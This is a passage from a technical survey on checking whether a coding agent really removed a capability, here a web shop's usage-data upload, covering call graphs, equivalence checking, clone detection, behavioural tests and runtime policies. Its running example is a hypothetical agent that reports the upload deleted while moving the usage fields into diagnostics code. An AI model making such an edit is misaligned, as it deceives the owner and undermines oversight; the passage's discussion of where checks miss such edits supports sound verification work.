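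More precise algorithms missed more in these comparisons. FlowDroid, a tool for finding data leaks, missed an average of 1,294 executed methods per app with class hierarchy analysis and 1,965 with the most precise algorithm it offers. Missed entry points were a major cause. In a typical app, about one in six of the methods that ran had no caller in the app's own code, and the tools often failed to identify them as methods the system could call. Missing one such method can also cause a tool to miss hundreds of others reached through it.

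Ordinary Java programs seem to be easier. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite an earlier study of 31 such programs in which static call graphs had a median recall of 88.4%. The calls that the graphs miss could still include the one that keeps the capability reachable.

### Warnings about gaps in the graph

Call graphs would be safer to use if tools reported where a graph might be incomplete. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) presents CGRizz, a system that adds such warnings to three Java analysers. CGRizz finds calls that happen at run time but are missing from the static graph, and uses a language model to suggest why the analyser missed each one. It accepts an explanation only if it can detect the suspected pattern in the running program, reproduce the missing call in a small test program, and make a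 warning appear at the responsible place in the analyser.

CGRizz examined 1,459 missing calls. It explained 151 individually, and the researchers confirmed all of those explanations by hand. It matched another 1,227 to causes it had already found. When the researchers had it analyse 100 of the matched calls separately, 86 had the cause it had assigned. Analysing one missing call took about 30 minutes on average.

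The resulting warnings also covered between 74% and 92% of the missing calls in programs that CGRizz had not learned from, depending on the analyser. The study doesn't measure how many warnings are false alarms, because a call that never happened in the test runs may still be possible. The causes found in small programs written to test analysers accounted for only 2.9% of the missing calls in real software, so an analyser's score on such tests is a poor guide to how it will handle real software such as a web shop.

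An owner could also make the program easier to analyse. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent the reports on 47 missing calls and asked it to rewrite the code without changing what the program did. It succeeded in 30 cases. In one, an analyser couldn't tell what kind of network connection a program was creating, and a single change made 31 missing calls visible. The owner could ask for this kind of rewrite before requesting the removal, but would then have to check that edit too.

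### What to do with each result

If the check finds a path, the owner can inspect an ordered list of functions that ends at a forbidden operation. The path may be harmless because a condition never holds, or because the program needs the same operation for another purpose. A reviewer can read the code along the path or try to trigger it, and either may quickly show whether the path is harmless.

If the check finds no path, there is nothing to inspect, so the value of the result depends on how much the call graph missed. Suppose that one removal in five fails, and that the check misses half of the failures but never flags a successful removal. Finding no path then lowers the chance of failure only from 20% to about 11%. In Python, where programs often pass functions around as values, the check may miss half of the failures or more. Finding no path should be stronger evidence in Go, because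 its stricter type rules make calls easier to trace and Capslock reports most of the kinds of code it can't follow. However, Google's list of caveats doesn't include how often the tool misses something.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried replacing some "not reachable" verdicts with "unknown" when the graph looked incomplete near a function. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five that involved a security warning, including the one for the upload function. The missing arrows were several calls away, so the code around those functions looked normal.

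Running the check on the old version first, as with a taint rule, would have exposed the problem with asciinema, because the check would have found no path to the upload even though the upload worked in that version.

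## Semantic diff, equivalence checking and the search for rewritten copies

A semantic diff compares two versions of a program by structure or behaviour rather than line by line. A reviewer who has the program from before and after the edit can compare them this way without a list of forbidden operations. Most of the tools come from work on refactoring, bug fixing and compilers, where developers want to confirm that a program still behaves as it did. A removal has to change one behaviour and keep the others, so a result of "same" or "different" isn't enough to show whether it worked.

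### Comparing syntax trees

GumTree, a widely used tool, parses both versions of a file into syntax trees and pairs the largest pieces of code that are identical in both. It then pairs bigger units, such as functions, if enough of their contents already match. It derives a list of edits from these pairs. Code with no match counts as added or deleted, code whose match is somewhere else counts as moved, and code whose match has a different name or value counts as updated.

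For the agent's edit, the list would contain the deletion of `upload_usage`, the deletion of its call at checkout, and the new code for the four fields in `diagnostics.py`. If the agent had instead moved the old lines into `diagnostics.py`, GumTree would report a deletion in one file and an addition in another without connecting them, because it compares one file at a time. Refactoring-aware tools such as RefactoringMiner, originally built for Java, match functions across all the files in an edit and describe changes in developers' terms, such as "method moved". If the agent reported the upload function as deleted, the list would show that it had been moved.

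No tree comparison would connect the agent's new code with the deleted function, because they share too little structure. The reviewer would see four added fields and have to work out what they mean.

The list of additions is still useful. If the old program had only one way to upload the data, any rewritten copy must involve code, a setting or a dependency that the edit added or changed, so the owner can limit the search to those. This fails if the program already had a second way to upload the data, as with the Facebook component in Zoom's app, because the diff would then show only the deletion.

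### Proving that two versions agree

Proof-based tools compare what two versions of a program do on all inputs. They turn both versions into formulas that share one unknown input, then use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for an input that makes the outputs differ. If the solver finds one, the owner has an example to run. If it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent. The general problem is undecidable, so every such tool fails to reach an answer for some pairs.

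Much of the design effort goes into avoiding repeated analysis of the same functions. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) describes the main approaches. Once the Regression Verification Tool has matched two versions of a function as equivalent, it replaces both with the same abstract function. SymDiff writes a single formula that relates the inputs and outputs of a procedure's two versions. Differential symbolic execution follows the paths through both programs using symbols in place of actual values, and usually returns inputs on which the programs differ.

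Given a model of what `post` does, differential symbolic execution could report that the web shop no longer makes a separate upload after each order and that its diagnostic message has four more fields. The extra fields would alert a careful reviewer. A tool that returned only a verdict would report "not equivalent" for this edit, as it would for a clean deletion.

Developers who fix a bug have a similar problem, because they also want one behaviour to change. Charalambous and colleagues set out three standards for comparing an old version f₁ with a new version f₂:

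- **Full equivalence:** f₁ and f₂ terminate on the same inputs and give the same outputs.
- **Partial equivalence:** if f₁ terminates on x, then f₁(x) = f₂(x).
- **Conditional equivalence:** if f₁(x) satisfies a property φ, then f₁(x) = f₂(x).

Conditional equivalence requires the new version to match the old one only where the old one satisfied a condition φ. Elsewhere the new version may do anything, so a fix can change the faulty behaviour. Defining φ as "sends no usage data" doesn't work for the shop, because the old version sends usage data after every order. No order satisfies φ, so the new version may handle orders in any way. A version that never charged the card would pass, and so would one that still uploaded the data.

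The shop would do better to compare only part of the output. In an example from the same paper, an old function shrinks a box's width but mistakenly leaves its height unchanged, and the new version shrinks both. The rest of the program reads only the width, so the check compares only the width and accepts the fix. The shop's owner could likewise compare card charges and confirmation pages and ignore messages to the analytics company. The agent's edit would correctly pass, with a proof that it preserved the charges and pages, but the owner would need a separate check to determine whether the upload is gone.

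The paper's new idea is to describe the old function with a contract, a short formal statement of what the function requires, what it may modify and what it guarantees. A language model proposes the contract, and the verifier ESBMC checks that it covers everything the old function can do. If the check fails, the model gets the counterexample and tries again, up to five times. Once a contract passes, ESBMC substitutes it for the old function and compares it with the new function. Because the contract allows at least everything the old function does, a loose contract can cause a false alarm but not a false proof.

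Charalambous and colleagues tested the checker on EqBench-C, a set of 272 pairs of C programs labelled equivalent or different. Without contracts, it reached a verdict on 70 pairs and timed out or hit an error on the rest. It never declared two different programs equivalent, but it reported differences in 14 pairs labelled equivalent. Some of these reports were correct, since the team found that nine such labels were wrong.

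Adding contracts for the undecided pairs raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106, depending on the language model, but most of the additional verdicts were false alarms. With Claude Opus 4.8, 9 of the 35 additional verdicts were correct. With another model, the checker classified one pair as equivalent that the dataset labels different. Those two programs agree on all inputs for which the old one terminates, which are the only inputs the check covers.

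The checker rarely gives false reassurance, which is valuable when checking a removal, but the method is far from handling a web shop. It works on C, and EqBench-C consists of specially written programs, not production code. Both versions of a function must take the same parameters, but a removal often deletes one. The only side effects it compares are changes made through pointers passed to the function, so it would not detect a message sent over the network.

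### Comparing the edit with a reference removal

Equivalence checking suits a removal much better if the owner has a trusted reference. Let P be the old program, as before, and let R be a version that somebody has checked: it never uploads the usage fields, and everything else works as in P. If the agent's version Q behaves like R on every input x, then

keep(Q(x)) = keep(R(x)) = keep(P(x))

so Q meets the preservation condition. Q also meets the absence condition, because R never produces the forbidden effect. A single proof of equivalence covers both.

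The table shows what a perfect checker would report for three possible edits.

| The edited shop compared with | Agent changes nothing | Only `upload_usage` and its call deleted | Agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old version, on all pages and messages | Same | Different | Different |
| The old version, on prices, payments and pages only | Same | Same | Same |
| A reference removal, on all pages and messages | Different | Same | Different |

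Only the comparison with the reference distinguishes the clean deletion from the two failures. If the owner counted "same" as a good result, an agent that did nothing would pass both comparisons with the old version.

The reference only has to behave correctly, so it can be code that nobody would want to maintain. The owner can therefore make one without doing the full removal assigned to the agent. If the shop has a setting that turns the upload off, the old version with that setting applied can be the reference. DoorDash's feature flags could supply references in this way, because each flag already selects between the behaviour to keep and the behaviour to remove. If there is no such setting, the owner could empty the body of `upload_usage` in a test copy of the old shop, so that calling it does nothing.

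The check cannot detect a fault that the reference also has. The vLLM developers who turned off request logging still found requests in their logs, because two statements did not check the option. An edit that still logged requests in those two places would have passed an equivalence check against that version. The owner should confirm that the reference sends no usage data before relying on it.

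The result also depends on what the comparison covers. If it covers only what the checkout function returns, the agent's edit will look identical to the reference, since the customer sees the same confirmation page. If it treats the settings as fixed, a Guard-and-Go patch will look identical for as long as its setting is off. But covering too much, such as log messages, causes false alarms. With the upload turned off, the old shop might log "usage upload disabled", while a clean deletion logs nothing.

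### Judgement by language models

A language model can assess code that a solver cannot handle, such as an online shop built on a web framework and several outside libraries. Its assessment isn't a proof, so its value depends on how often it is right.

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, a study from Meta, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave models two patches for the same bug and asked whether both would produce the same test results. The models could explore the repository but not run its code. Some had to fill in a template by describing each patch, tracing every test through both and, if the results differed, giving a counterexample. In one case, both patches seemed to print a two-digit year. When using the template, the model looked up the function `format` and found that the project had replaced Python's standard version with one that would crash on this input. Without the template, the model assumed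 that `format` was the standard version and called the patches equivalent.

On 200 patches, half of them correct, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93.0% accuracy with the template when it could read the tests for the bug. Without the template it reached 87.0%. Models that answered in a single call, without exploring the repository, scored between 80.0% and 87.5%, depending on the model and whether it saw the full files. A plain measure of text similarity reached 73% with the threshold that worked best on the same data.

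A second set of 170 pairs was harder because the researchers chose patches that looked alike. The template raised accuracy on this set from 78.2% to 88.8% and nearly tripled the number of steps. Most of the gain came from equivalent patches, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. Accuracy on patches that differed rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the model still called about one in six of them equivalent. An owner who compares an edit with a reference removal would accept a failed removal if the model made this error.

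The study's definition of equivalence is a bigger obstacle. Two patches are equivalent if the same tests pass and fail. The shop's tests pass after both a clean deletion and the agent's edit, so a model that answered Ugare and Chandra's question perfectly would call the two equivalent. To tell them apart, the owner would have to add a test for the upload or ask about the messages that leave the shop.

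*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) presents FEAGENT, a system that defines equivalence more broadly. It compares return values, errors, changes to the caller's data, and external effects such as network messages and database writes. The system first builds a graph of each program and lists the points where the two might differ. One model proposes inputs aimed at those points. Two other models each predict what one of the programs will do, without seeing the other program or the other prediction, so neither can adjust its prediction to match the other. A conventional program then compares the predictions and returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear".

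FEAGENT's answer differed from the existing label for 230 of 1,200 pairs of Python programs from EquiBench, a benchmark unrelated to EqBench-C. Kachroo and colleagues checked these disagreements by running the code and, in 216 cases, found an input on which two programs labelled equivalent gave different outputs. In one pair, both programs divide two numbers and add up the first digits after the decimal point. For the first 16 digits of 10 divided by 3, one returns 48 and the other returns 50, because the second rounds the result.

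All 216 errors were in the two subsets where the algorithm had changed, and they affected more than half of the pairs labelled equivalent there. In the third subset, where only variables differed, all five of FEAGENT's objections were wrong. Accuracy scores from the two changed-algorithm subsets are a poor measure of how well a model recognises equivalence, because many of the labels were wrong.

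FEAGENT also checked 331 patches that an agent had written for SWE-bench Verified and that passed every test. It flagged 109 as different from the developer's patch, and running the code confirmed 94 of them, or 28.4% of all the patches. In one, both versions of a function returned nothing, but the developer's version cleared a whole cache and the agent's cleared only part of it. The difference is in a side effect, as in the web shop's problem.

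About 86% of FEAGENT's alarms on these patches were therefore correct. Its recall is unknown because nobody ran the patches it didn't flag. A patch can also differ from the developer's without being wrong. Kachroo and colleagues call behaviour that the reference lacks an "extension" and note that one has to know the task to decide whether an extension is desirable. Compared with a reference removal, the four extra fields in the shop's diagnostic message would be an extension, and the removal request makes clear that the owner doesn't want them.

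### Searching for code that does the same job

Without a reference, the owner can start from the deleted function and look for other code that does the same thing. Researchers usually sort code clones, which are pieces of code that resemble each other, into four types.

| Type | How the copy may differ from the original | A copy of `upload_usage` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | The same function in another file |
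| 2 | Also names and fixed values | The same function with new names |
| 3 | Also some added, removed or changed statements | The function with a condition around the sending step |
| 4 | Different code with the same functionality | A new function that collects and sends the fields another way |

Text and tree matching can find the first two types and many examples of the third. Type 4 corresponds to the functional clone. Researchers have mostly tried to detect it with trained models, which usually take two functions and predict whether they do the same thing.

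The agent's edit doesn't fit any of the types well. The routine in `diagnostics.py` mainly reports errors and loading times, and the upload is a small part of it. A detector that compares the purpose of whole functions should therefore not classify the routine and `upload_usage` as clones. But the owner needs to know whether the routine also does what the deleted function did.

BigCloneBench, the field's best-known dataset, does not separate the two questions. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) traces the problem to how its makers built it. Human judges looked at single Java methods and decided whether each contained a given function, such as copying a file, even if the method mostly did something else. In 88% of cases, only one judge labelled the method. The makers then automatically paired methods that shared a function, which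 produced more than eight million "true" clones.

The pairs served their original purpose of testing how many textually similar clones a tool could find. Later researchers used the least similar pairs to train and test detectors of functional clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul had people examine 406 of these pairs and estimated that, in 93.9% of the group they sampled from, the two pieces of code did not have the same main function. They also estimated that the faulty labels could have affected results in 128 of 179 papers that used the dataset. Earlier researchers had scored well on the dataset with a simple model that matched the names in the code.

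The owner's question is close to the one BigCloneBench's judges answered, but a high score on the benchmark doesn't show whether a detector can recognise a function inside a larger method or has only learned patterns specific to the dataset.

A deleted function is also likely to do something that a detector has never seen in training. BigCloneBench covers only 43 functions, and uploading a shop's usage data is not among them. Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, measured how much this matters. They report F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

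F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Three detectors trained to find code clones had published F1 scores between 93.8% and 97.8%, but scored on average 31 points lower on functions missing from their training data. General language models lost only about 3 points when their example pairs came from other functions, but they started from lower scores. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a small DeepSeek model scored between 59% and 68%, and missed between a third and a half of the clones.

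Those language models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Labelling errors may also partly explain the low scores. Kitsios and colleagues corrected an imbalance in BigCloneBench but kept its labels, so a model that correctly rejected a mislabelled pair would have been marked wrong.

Comments can help a search find rewritten code. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) combined code with its documentation to find clones in Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The method reached a recall of 97% and an F1 of 74%, which implies a precision of about 60%. Solidity developers implement many standard functions under standard names, such as `transferFrom`, which makes clones easier to find. In the web shop, the agent would have written the comments as well as the new code, and a comment calling the fields "diagnostic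 data" could mislead the search.

*HyClone* (2025) uses a language model to discard pairs of Python code that are clearly not clones, then runs the remaining pairs on generated inputs and compares the results. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that code with matching outputs may still behave differently in untested cases. For `upload_usage`, the comparison would have to record network messages, because the function sends data and may return nothing.

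The closest existing system to the owner's search is *VulCoCo* (2025), which looks for copies of a known vulnerable function. It collects candidates with a similarity search, then gives a language model each candidate along with the vulnerable function and its corrected version, and asks whether the candidate still has the flaw. It also instructs the model not to flag code merely because it calls the vulnerable function. A removal check could work the same way, using the deleted function as the query and the code that the edit added or changed as the candidates. The prompt would need rewording so that the model looks for the upload inside larger functions. For a small edit, the check could have the model examine every changed function and skip the similarity search, which might have missed `diagnostics.py`.

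### Checking what is installed

Removing a capability from the source code doesn't guarantee that it is gone from the running program. At Knight Capital, seven servers had the new code, but the eighth still had the old function. Patch-presence testing checks for this by determining whether a compiled program was built before or after a known source change.

*Lares* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find the part of the compiled program that corresponds to the changed source code. A solver then checks whether that part's logic matches the old or the new version, and if the solver can't tell, the language model decides. Deletions are awkward because they add no code to look for. Lares therefore takes the part of the program that most resembles the deleted lines and tests whether code that remains in the new source matches it better.

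On 73 known vulnerabilities in four open-source projects, Lares had an average F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.67 and 0.68 for two older tools. Each case cost about $0.20. Its average precision was 0.72, so 28% of the functions it classified as patched were still vulnerable. A "patched" result therefore doesn't prove that the old code is gone.

Lares also needs another tool to locate the function first, and it checks only for the old or new form of that function. It could have helped find Power Peg on the eighth server, but it would not find upload code that an agent had rewritten elsewhere. Python programs normally run from their source files, so for them it is simpler and more reliable to compare the files on each server with the approved version.

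### Code that has been renamed, split or restructured

Small code changes can make trained clone detectors much less reliable. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) retested 14 detectors after making small changes to names, expressions, statements and loops that preserved the programs' behaviour. Of the 25 combinations of a trained detector and a dataset with F1 above 90% on the original code, 21 fell by at least 10 points. In one of the largest drops, the F1 of CodeBERT, a model trained on code and text, fell from 94.1% to 19.9% on a set of programming-contest solutions.

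More edits did not always cause larger losses, so an owner can't assume that a lightly edited copy will be easy to find. Xu and colleagues also left out changes that divide work among several functions, replace library calls or use another algorithm. A rewritten upload could include any of these changes, and function-by-function detectors would probably perform worse on them, since there may be no single function that resembles the original.

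*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studied much heavier changes. Coding agents rewrote whole repositories, keeping the behaviour that tests could check, and the researchers tested whether detectors could trace each rewrite to its source. The best detector that covered the full benchmark scored a related pair above an unrelated pair 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the true source first among 20 candidates in 22% of cases. The source both ranked first and scored above the level reached by independently written programs of the same kind in only 1% of cases.

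An agent that removes one function usually changes much less than this, so the web shop should be easier. But the gap between 22% and 1% matters for any similarity search. Even after a perfect removal, some function in the shop will be the closest match to `upload_usage`. That function might well be the card payment routine, because it also gathers customer data and sends it to another company. A reviewer can use the ranking to decide what to read first, but not to establish that a copy exists.

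Language models that explore a repository seem to depend less on surface details. In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 25 repair tasks from two Java projects, before and after renaming about 900 items per task and restructuring some of the code. Neither agent clearly lost accuracy after the changes, though both tended to explore more of the repository. Results varied too much between runs to rule out a real loss, and the tasks involved fixing code, not comparing versions. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, however, reports experiments in which models worked best with the original names.

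Renaming variables doesn't affect proof-based comparison, because the solver works only with the values they hold. Splitting a function also makes no difference in principle if the tool compares the two versions at a shared entry point, such as the checkout function. But comparing there makes the proof larger, because the solver has to analyze everything the checkout function calls, and it often couldn't handle even the small programs in EqBench-C.

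## Running the program before and after the edit

Even if a web shop is too complicated for a solver to analyze, a tester can place the same order before and after the edit and compare what the shop does. As with noninterference, this works wherever the upload code is, provided the tester records all the traffic. However, the recording covers only the orders the tester placed.

### Comparing recorded effects

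*Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares versions in this way to check a new release of a Python package for malicious behaviour before a program starts using it. The system finds the package functions that the program refers to, and a language model writes a short script that calls them. The system runs the script in an isolated environment and records the network addresses it tries to contact, the secrets it reads, the files it leaves behind and the other programs it starts. It then discards details that differ between any two runs, such as temporary file names, to produce a behavioural fingerprint.

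Preflight repeats this with an earlier release and subtracts. If F(P, A) is the fingerprint of package P when program A's functions are exercised, P_v the new release and P_b the earlier one, the change is

Δ = F(P_v, A) \ F(P_b, A)

The sign \ means "without", so Δ contains everything the new release did that the earlier one did not. Jandali and colleagues look for new effects instead of treating all network use as suspicious, because many harmless packages use the network.

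For a removal, subtraction looks in the wrong place, because a capability that survives the edit isn't new. Let F(P) and F(Q) be the effects of the old and new versions on the same test orders, and D the forbidden effects. The forbidden effects that both versions still show are

F(P) ∩ F(Q) ∩ D

where ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. In the web shop, suppose that the tester records which fields go to which company. The old version sends card details to the payment company, and it sends errors, loading times and the four usage fields to the analytics company.

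| Comparison with the old version | Only `upload_usage` and its call deleted | Agent's edit |
|---|---|---|
| New effects, F(Q) \ F(P) | None | None |
| Forbidden effects in both versions, F(P) ∩ F(Q) ∩ D | None | All four usage fields go to the analytics company |

Subtraction gives the same empty result for the successful removal and the failed one. Only the intersection distinguishes them.

The intersection works only if the fingerprint has the right level of detail. Preflight's fingerprint would be too coarse, because it records addresses and not the data sent to them. Recording the full text of each message would be too fine, because the agent's edit puts the fields into a different message. It would look as if the old message had been removed and an unrelated one added. The tester could instead record which fields go to which recipients by placing an order with a customer number and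 basket that occur nowhere else, then searching the outgoing messages for them.

The intersection also misses an upload that goes to a different company after the edit, since the old version never contacted that company. The owner should therefore also check the new version by itself, with D covering every recipient, and confirm that F(Q) ∩ D is empty. The owner still needs to run the old version to confirm that the order triggers the upload. If F(P) ∩ D is empty, the order never triggered it, and an empty F(Q) ∩ D is not evidence that the edit removed the upload.

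### Preflight's results

Jandali and colleagues tested Preflight on four real incidents in which attackers had tampered with a package. For LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, they tested the same tampered release in two programs. Preflight classified the release as clean in a program that only sent requests to models, because that program never ran the proxy server, the affected part of the package. When they ran the proxy server, LiteLLM contacted addresses and started programs that the earlier release had not, and Preflight classified it as malicious. It also classified the other three packages, Ultralytics, ctx and DurableTask, as malicious.

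The first LiteLLM verdict was reasonable for that program, but it is little evidence about the package. The researchers also added the proxy test as a separate exploratory test, and they knew which part was affected. The shop's owner may not know where a leftover upload is, and a test that browses the product pages but never places an order would find no upload before or after the edit.

The test also has to call the program's functions, not just start the program. When the researchers compared two kinds of scripts for Ultralytics and ctx, both attacks showed up only in the scripts that called the package's functions, not in those that just imported the package.

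The researchers listed in advance which kinds of effect each attack should produce, and among the successful runs, only the Ultralytics run recorded all of them. The LiteLLM proxy run showed the expected network contact, but it didn't show the program reading secrets or writing files, which were also expected. The DurableTask run showed neither of its expected effects, and two of the three addresses behind its verdict belonged to the test environment. One suspicious effect is enough to reject a package, but a removal check has to record the particular effect that the owner forbade. Isolation can make this harder by stopping a program before it reaches the later steps. If the test environment blocks the analytics company's address, the shop's software may stop before sending any data, so the tester should provide a stand-in server that answers normally.

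Preflight raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages, though with a sample that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The nine scripts in the incident tests cost about $0.03 in total.

### Writing tests that reach the edit

Tests written for the old version often don't compile on the new one, for instance because the edit renamed or deleted a function they call. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for Java that avoids this by testing the changed code through unchanged code that calls it. A language model also writes a new caller that works with both versions, which helps when the project has no suitable one. The model then writes tests for the callers, and the tool reports a behaviour change if any test gives different results on the two versions.

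Ayub and colleagues tested the tool on 183 edits from seven projects. It flagged no edit that left behaviour unchanged (100% precision), but it found only 53 of the 95 edits that changed behaviour. They report a recall of 58.9%, which apparently leaves out five edits on which the tool failed to run. Tests that used the generated callers exposed about 98% of the changes the tool found, while tests that used the project's own callers exposed about 15%.

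Language models that only read the edits had higher recall, at 77% to 92%, but 16% to 19% of their alarms were false.

After a removal, the owner hopes to see a change in the program's behavior. But a test that never triggers the upload being removed gives the same result before and after a clean deletion, which could make a successful removal look like a failure. *ADAPT* (2026), a study of automatically written tests for proposed edits, treats tests that pass on both versions as uninformative for this reason. A different result doesn't prove the removal succeeded either, because some other part of the edit may have caused it.

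Aiming tests at the edited lines works better than writing more tests. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) traces the call graph back from each changed function to a public function that a test can call. After each round, it tells the language model which changed lines the tests have not yet run. On 439 proposed edits to Python projects, it exposed a difference in behavior in 350, while an earlier tool, set to write more than four times as many tests, found one in 277. Across all 463 edits in the study, DiffTestGen exposed a difference in 78.2%, and some of the rest probably had no visible effect. On the larger set, it took about 16 minutes and $0.04 per edit.

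The study measures how much of an edit the tests have run by counting changed lines in both versions:

coverage = (changed lines run in old + changed lines run in new) / (changed lines in old + changed lines in new)

Coverage of the changed lines averaged 90.7%. Counting lines in the old version matters for removals, because when an edit only deletes code, all the changed lines are in that version. High coverage then means the tests ran most of the code the agent deleted. But DiffTestGen compares outputs and errors, so the tester would have to record network messages separately to detect the upload.

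### Changes that should and shouldn't happen

Developers intend most differences between versions. Hu, Cadar and Pradel examined 70 edits where only their tool had exposed a difference. A language model judged that seven contained an accidental fault, and five of those did. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends judging whether two versions differ separately from whether the difference is a fault, and using the requirements to decide the latter.

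Security patches, like removals, should change only one behaviour. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses the vulnerable program as the reference. An input that crashed the vulnerable program should not crash the patched one, and every other input should give the same result in both. In one example, a faulty patch stopped the crash by rejecting every valid name, so the program could no longer create a file it needed. The patch passed the project's tests, but running both versions on a valid name would expose the fault.

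Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 385 patches that stopped a crash in C and C++ programs. Of these, 134 were correct and 251 were faulty patches that the researchers had made by altering correct ones. Running the patched program and watching for new crashes caught only 6% of the faulty patches. Comparing the patched program with the old one caught 64% but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. The results depended heavily on where the inputs came from.

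| Method | Faulty patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run inputs made by altering the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Run inputs that a model wrote from the code and the crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Run inputs that a model wrote to confirm a difference it suspected in that patch | 64% | 18% |
| The same, but count only suspicions with a described visible effect | 62% | 13% |
| Run the inputs written for all patches | 71% | 30% |
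| Run nothing and rely on the model's suspicions | 79% | 19% |

The model caught the largest number of faulty patches without running any code, but its individual predictions were less reliable. About 65% of the 2,898 proposed inputs that the researchers ran produced a difference. The introduced faults were small, such as a reversed condition, and may be easier or harder to find than a real agent's mistakes.

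Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to weaknesses of the comparison itself. In some of the other cases, the developer had deliberately changed how the program handled inputs that never crashed it. The comparison can't show that such a change was deliberate.

Like conditional equivalence, the method doesn't suit the shop without changes, because every order triggers the old upload. The tester would have to compare selected effects instead of selected orders. DEEPDIFF also compares values written inside the edited function, so it could flag a correct deletion because the function no longer does the same work.

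### Capability policies for running programs

Recording can continue after the owner has accepted the edit. A run-time capability policy lists what each part of a program may do, and a monitor reports or blocks anything else. If upload code left in the program first runs six months later, the monitor may catch it even though no test did.

Such policies have mostly protected programs against tampered packages. Ohm, Pohl and Boes (2023), in *You Can Run But You Can't Hide*, used the code of a trusted version of each package to derive a policy for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Their modified Node.js then denied later versions any capability not in the policy. It stopped nine of ten past attacks, although the program crashed in five of the nine.

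Harmless updates often need new capabilities too. Ohm and colleagues examined past updates of the 1,000 packages that other packages depend on most, assuming they were all harmless. New capabilities appeared in 14.7% of patch updates, which should only fix bugs, 40.2% of minor updates and 62.5% of major ones. These are upper limits on false alarms, since a program might never use the part of the package that needs the capability. They still concluded that the method would probably raise too many false alarms, even for patch updates.

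*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) reduces the work by using only seven broad capabilities, such as "network" and "file-system". In the histories of six server projects, developers would have had to review less than one capability, on average, each time they updated existing packages. NodeShield prevented 66 of 67 known attacks. The exception was node-ipc, whose harmless version already used the file system and the network, so the attack needed no new capability.

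*GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) derives policies for Go programs by watching them run. It intercepts each of the program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a connection, and traces it to the package responsible. The researchers inserted malicious code into five large programs, one package at a time, producing 3,265 variants. GoLeash detected 98% of them. A single policy for each whole program detected only 32%, because some other package usually had the same capability legitimately. The monitoring added between 1.3% and 5.1% to the processor time for each request.

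The GoLeash researchers found no false alarms, but they checked for them on the same workload they had used to derive the policies, so none could have occurred. In Ohm and colleagues' data, updated packages often go beyond what an old policy allows.

To enforce a removal, the owner would delete a permission from the policy instead of waiting for a new one to appear. In a Go version of the shop, with usage and diagnostics in separate packages, the owner could deny the usage package network access. A Guard-and-Go patch that left the upload there would raise an alarm the first time its setting was on. But the agent's edit sends the fields from the diagnostics package, which already has network access for its ordinary reports, so the edit needs no new permission, as with node-ipc. GoLeash also checks which chain of packages led to each operation, so it might detect that the diagnostics code had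 started to read usage records, but it would raise the same alarm about any harmless edit that created a new chain.

### Inputs that nobody tried

All these methods are limited to the inputs that somebody ran, so Sarker and Lahiri call a patch with no known difference only "plausible" for those inputs.

For an upload that happens at random, the chance of missing it is easy to calculate. If it occurs in a share p of orders and the tester places n independent orders, the chance of never seeing it is

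(1 − p)ⁿ

If one order in 1,000 triggers an upload, a test of 500 orders has a 61% chance of missing it. The tester would need about 3,000 orders to reduce that to 5%. More orders don't help if the upload depends on something that stays the same throughout the test, such as the date or a setting. The tester can vary the settings, but ten settings with two values each make 1,024 combinations.

Automatic searches can find some rare inputs. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for backdoors, hidden functions that give access to anyone who knows the right input. The tool generates many inputs and prioritises those that reach new parts of the program. It then compares what the program asks the operating system to do on inputs that should have similar effects. ROSA found all 17 backdoors in its test collection, taking an hour and a half on average and leaving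 a person about seven suspicious behaviours to examine. An owner with both versions of the shop could use a similar search to find orders that still cause an upload. The search would have to vary settings and dates as well as orders, and a web shop takes more preparation to search than a program that reads a single file.

A test can leave much of a program's code unrun, and coverage figures show how much. Cornelissen and Balliu estimated NodeShield's false positive rate at 4.65% from runs that executed an average of only 15.3% of each program's lines, and at most 38.9%. The servers received just one request each. In Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of servers, GoLeash's workload exercised 441 packages, while Capslock's static map contained another 721 that GoLeash never observed.

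High coverage of the edited lines is reassuring only if the program had no other route to the capability outside the edit, such as Zoom's Facebook component. A line also counts as covered after it has run once, even if it would behave differently with another value. The coverage report is more useful for finding code that no test has run, which the owner can read or check with static analysis.

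## Tracking information through the agent's own session

The edited program doesn't record where its code came from, but the agent's session can. A session log lists the files the agent read, the text the model wrote, the tools it called and any notes it saved to memory. For the web shop, a short log might look like this:

1. Search the repository for "usage".
2. Read `usage.py`, which contains `upload_usage`.
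3. Read `diagnostics.py`.
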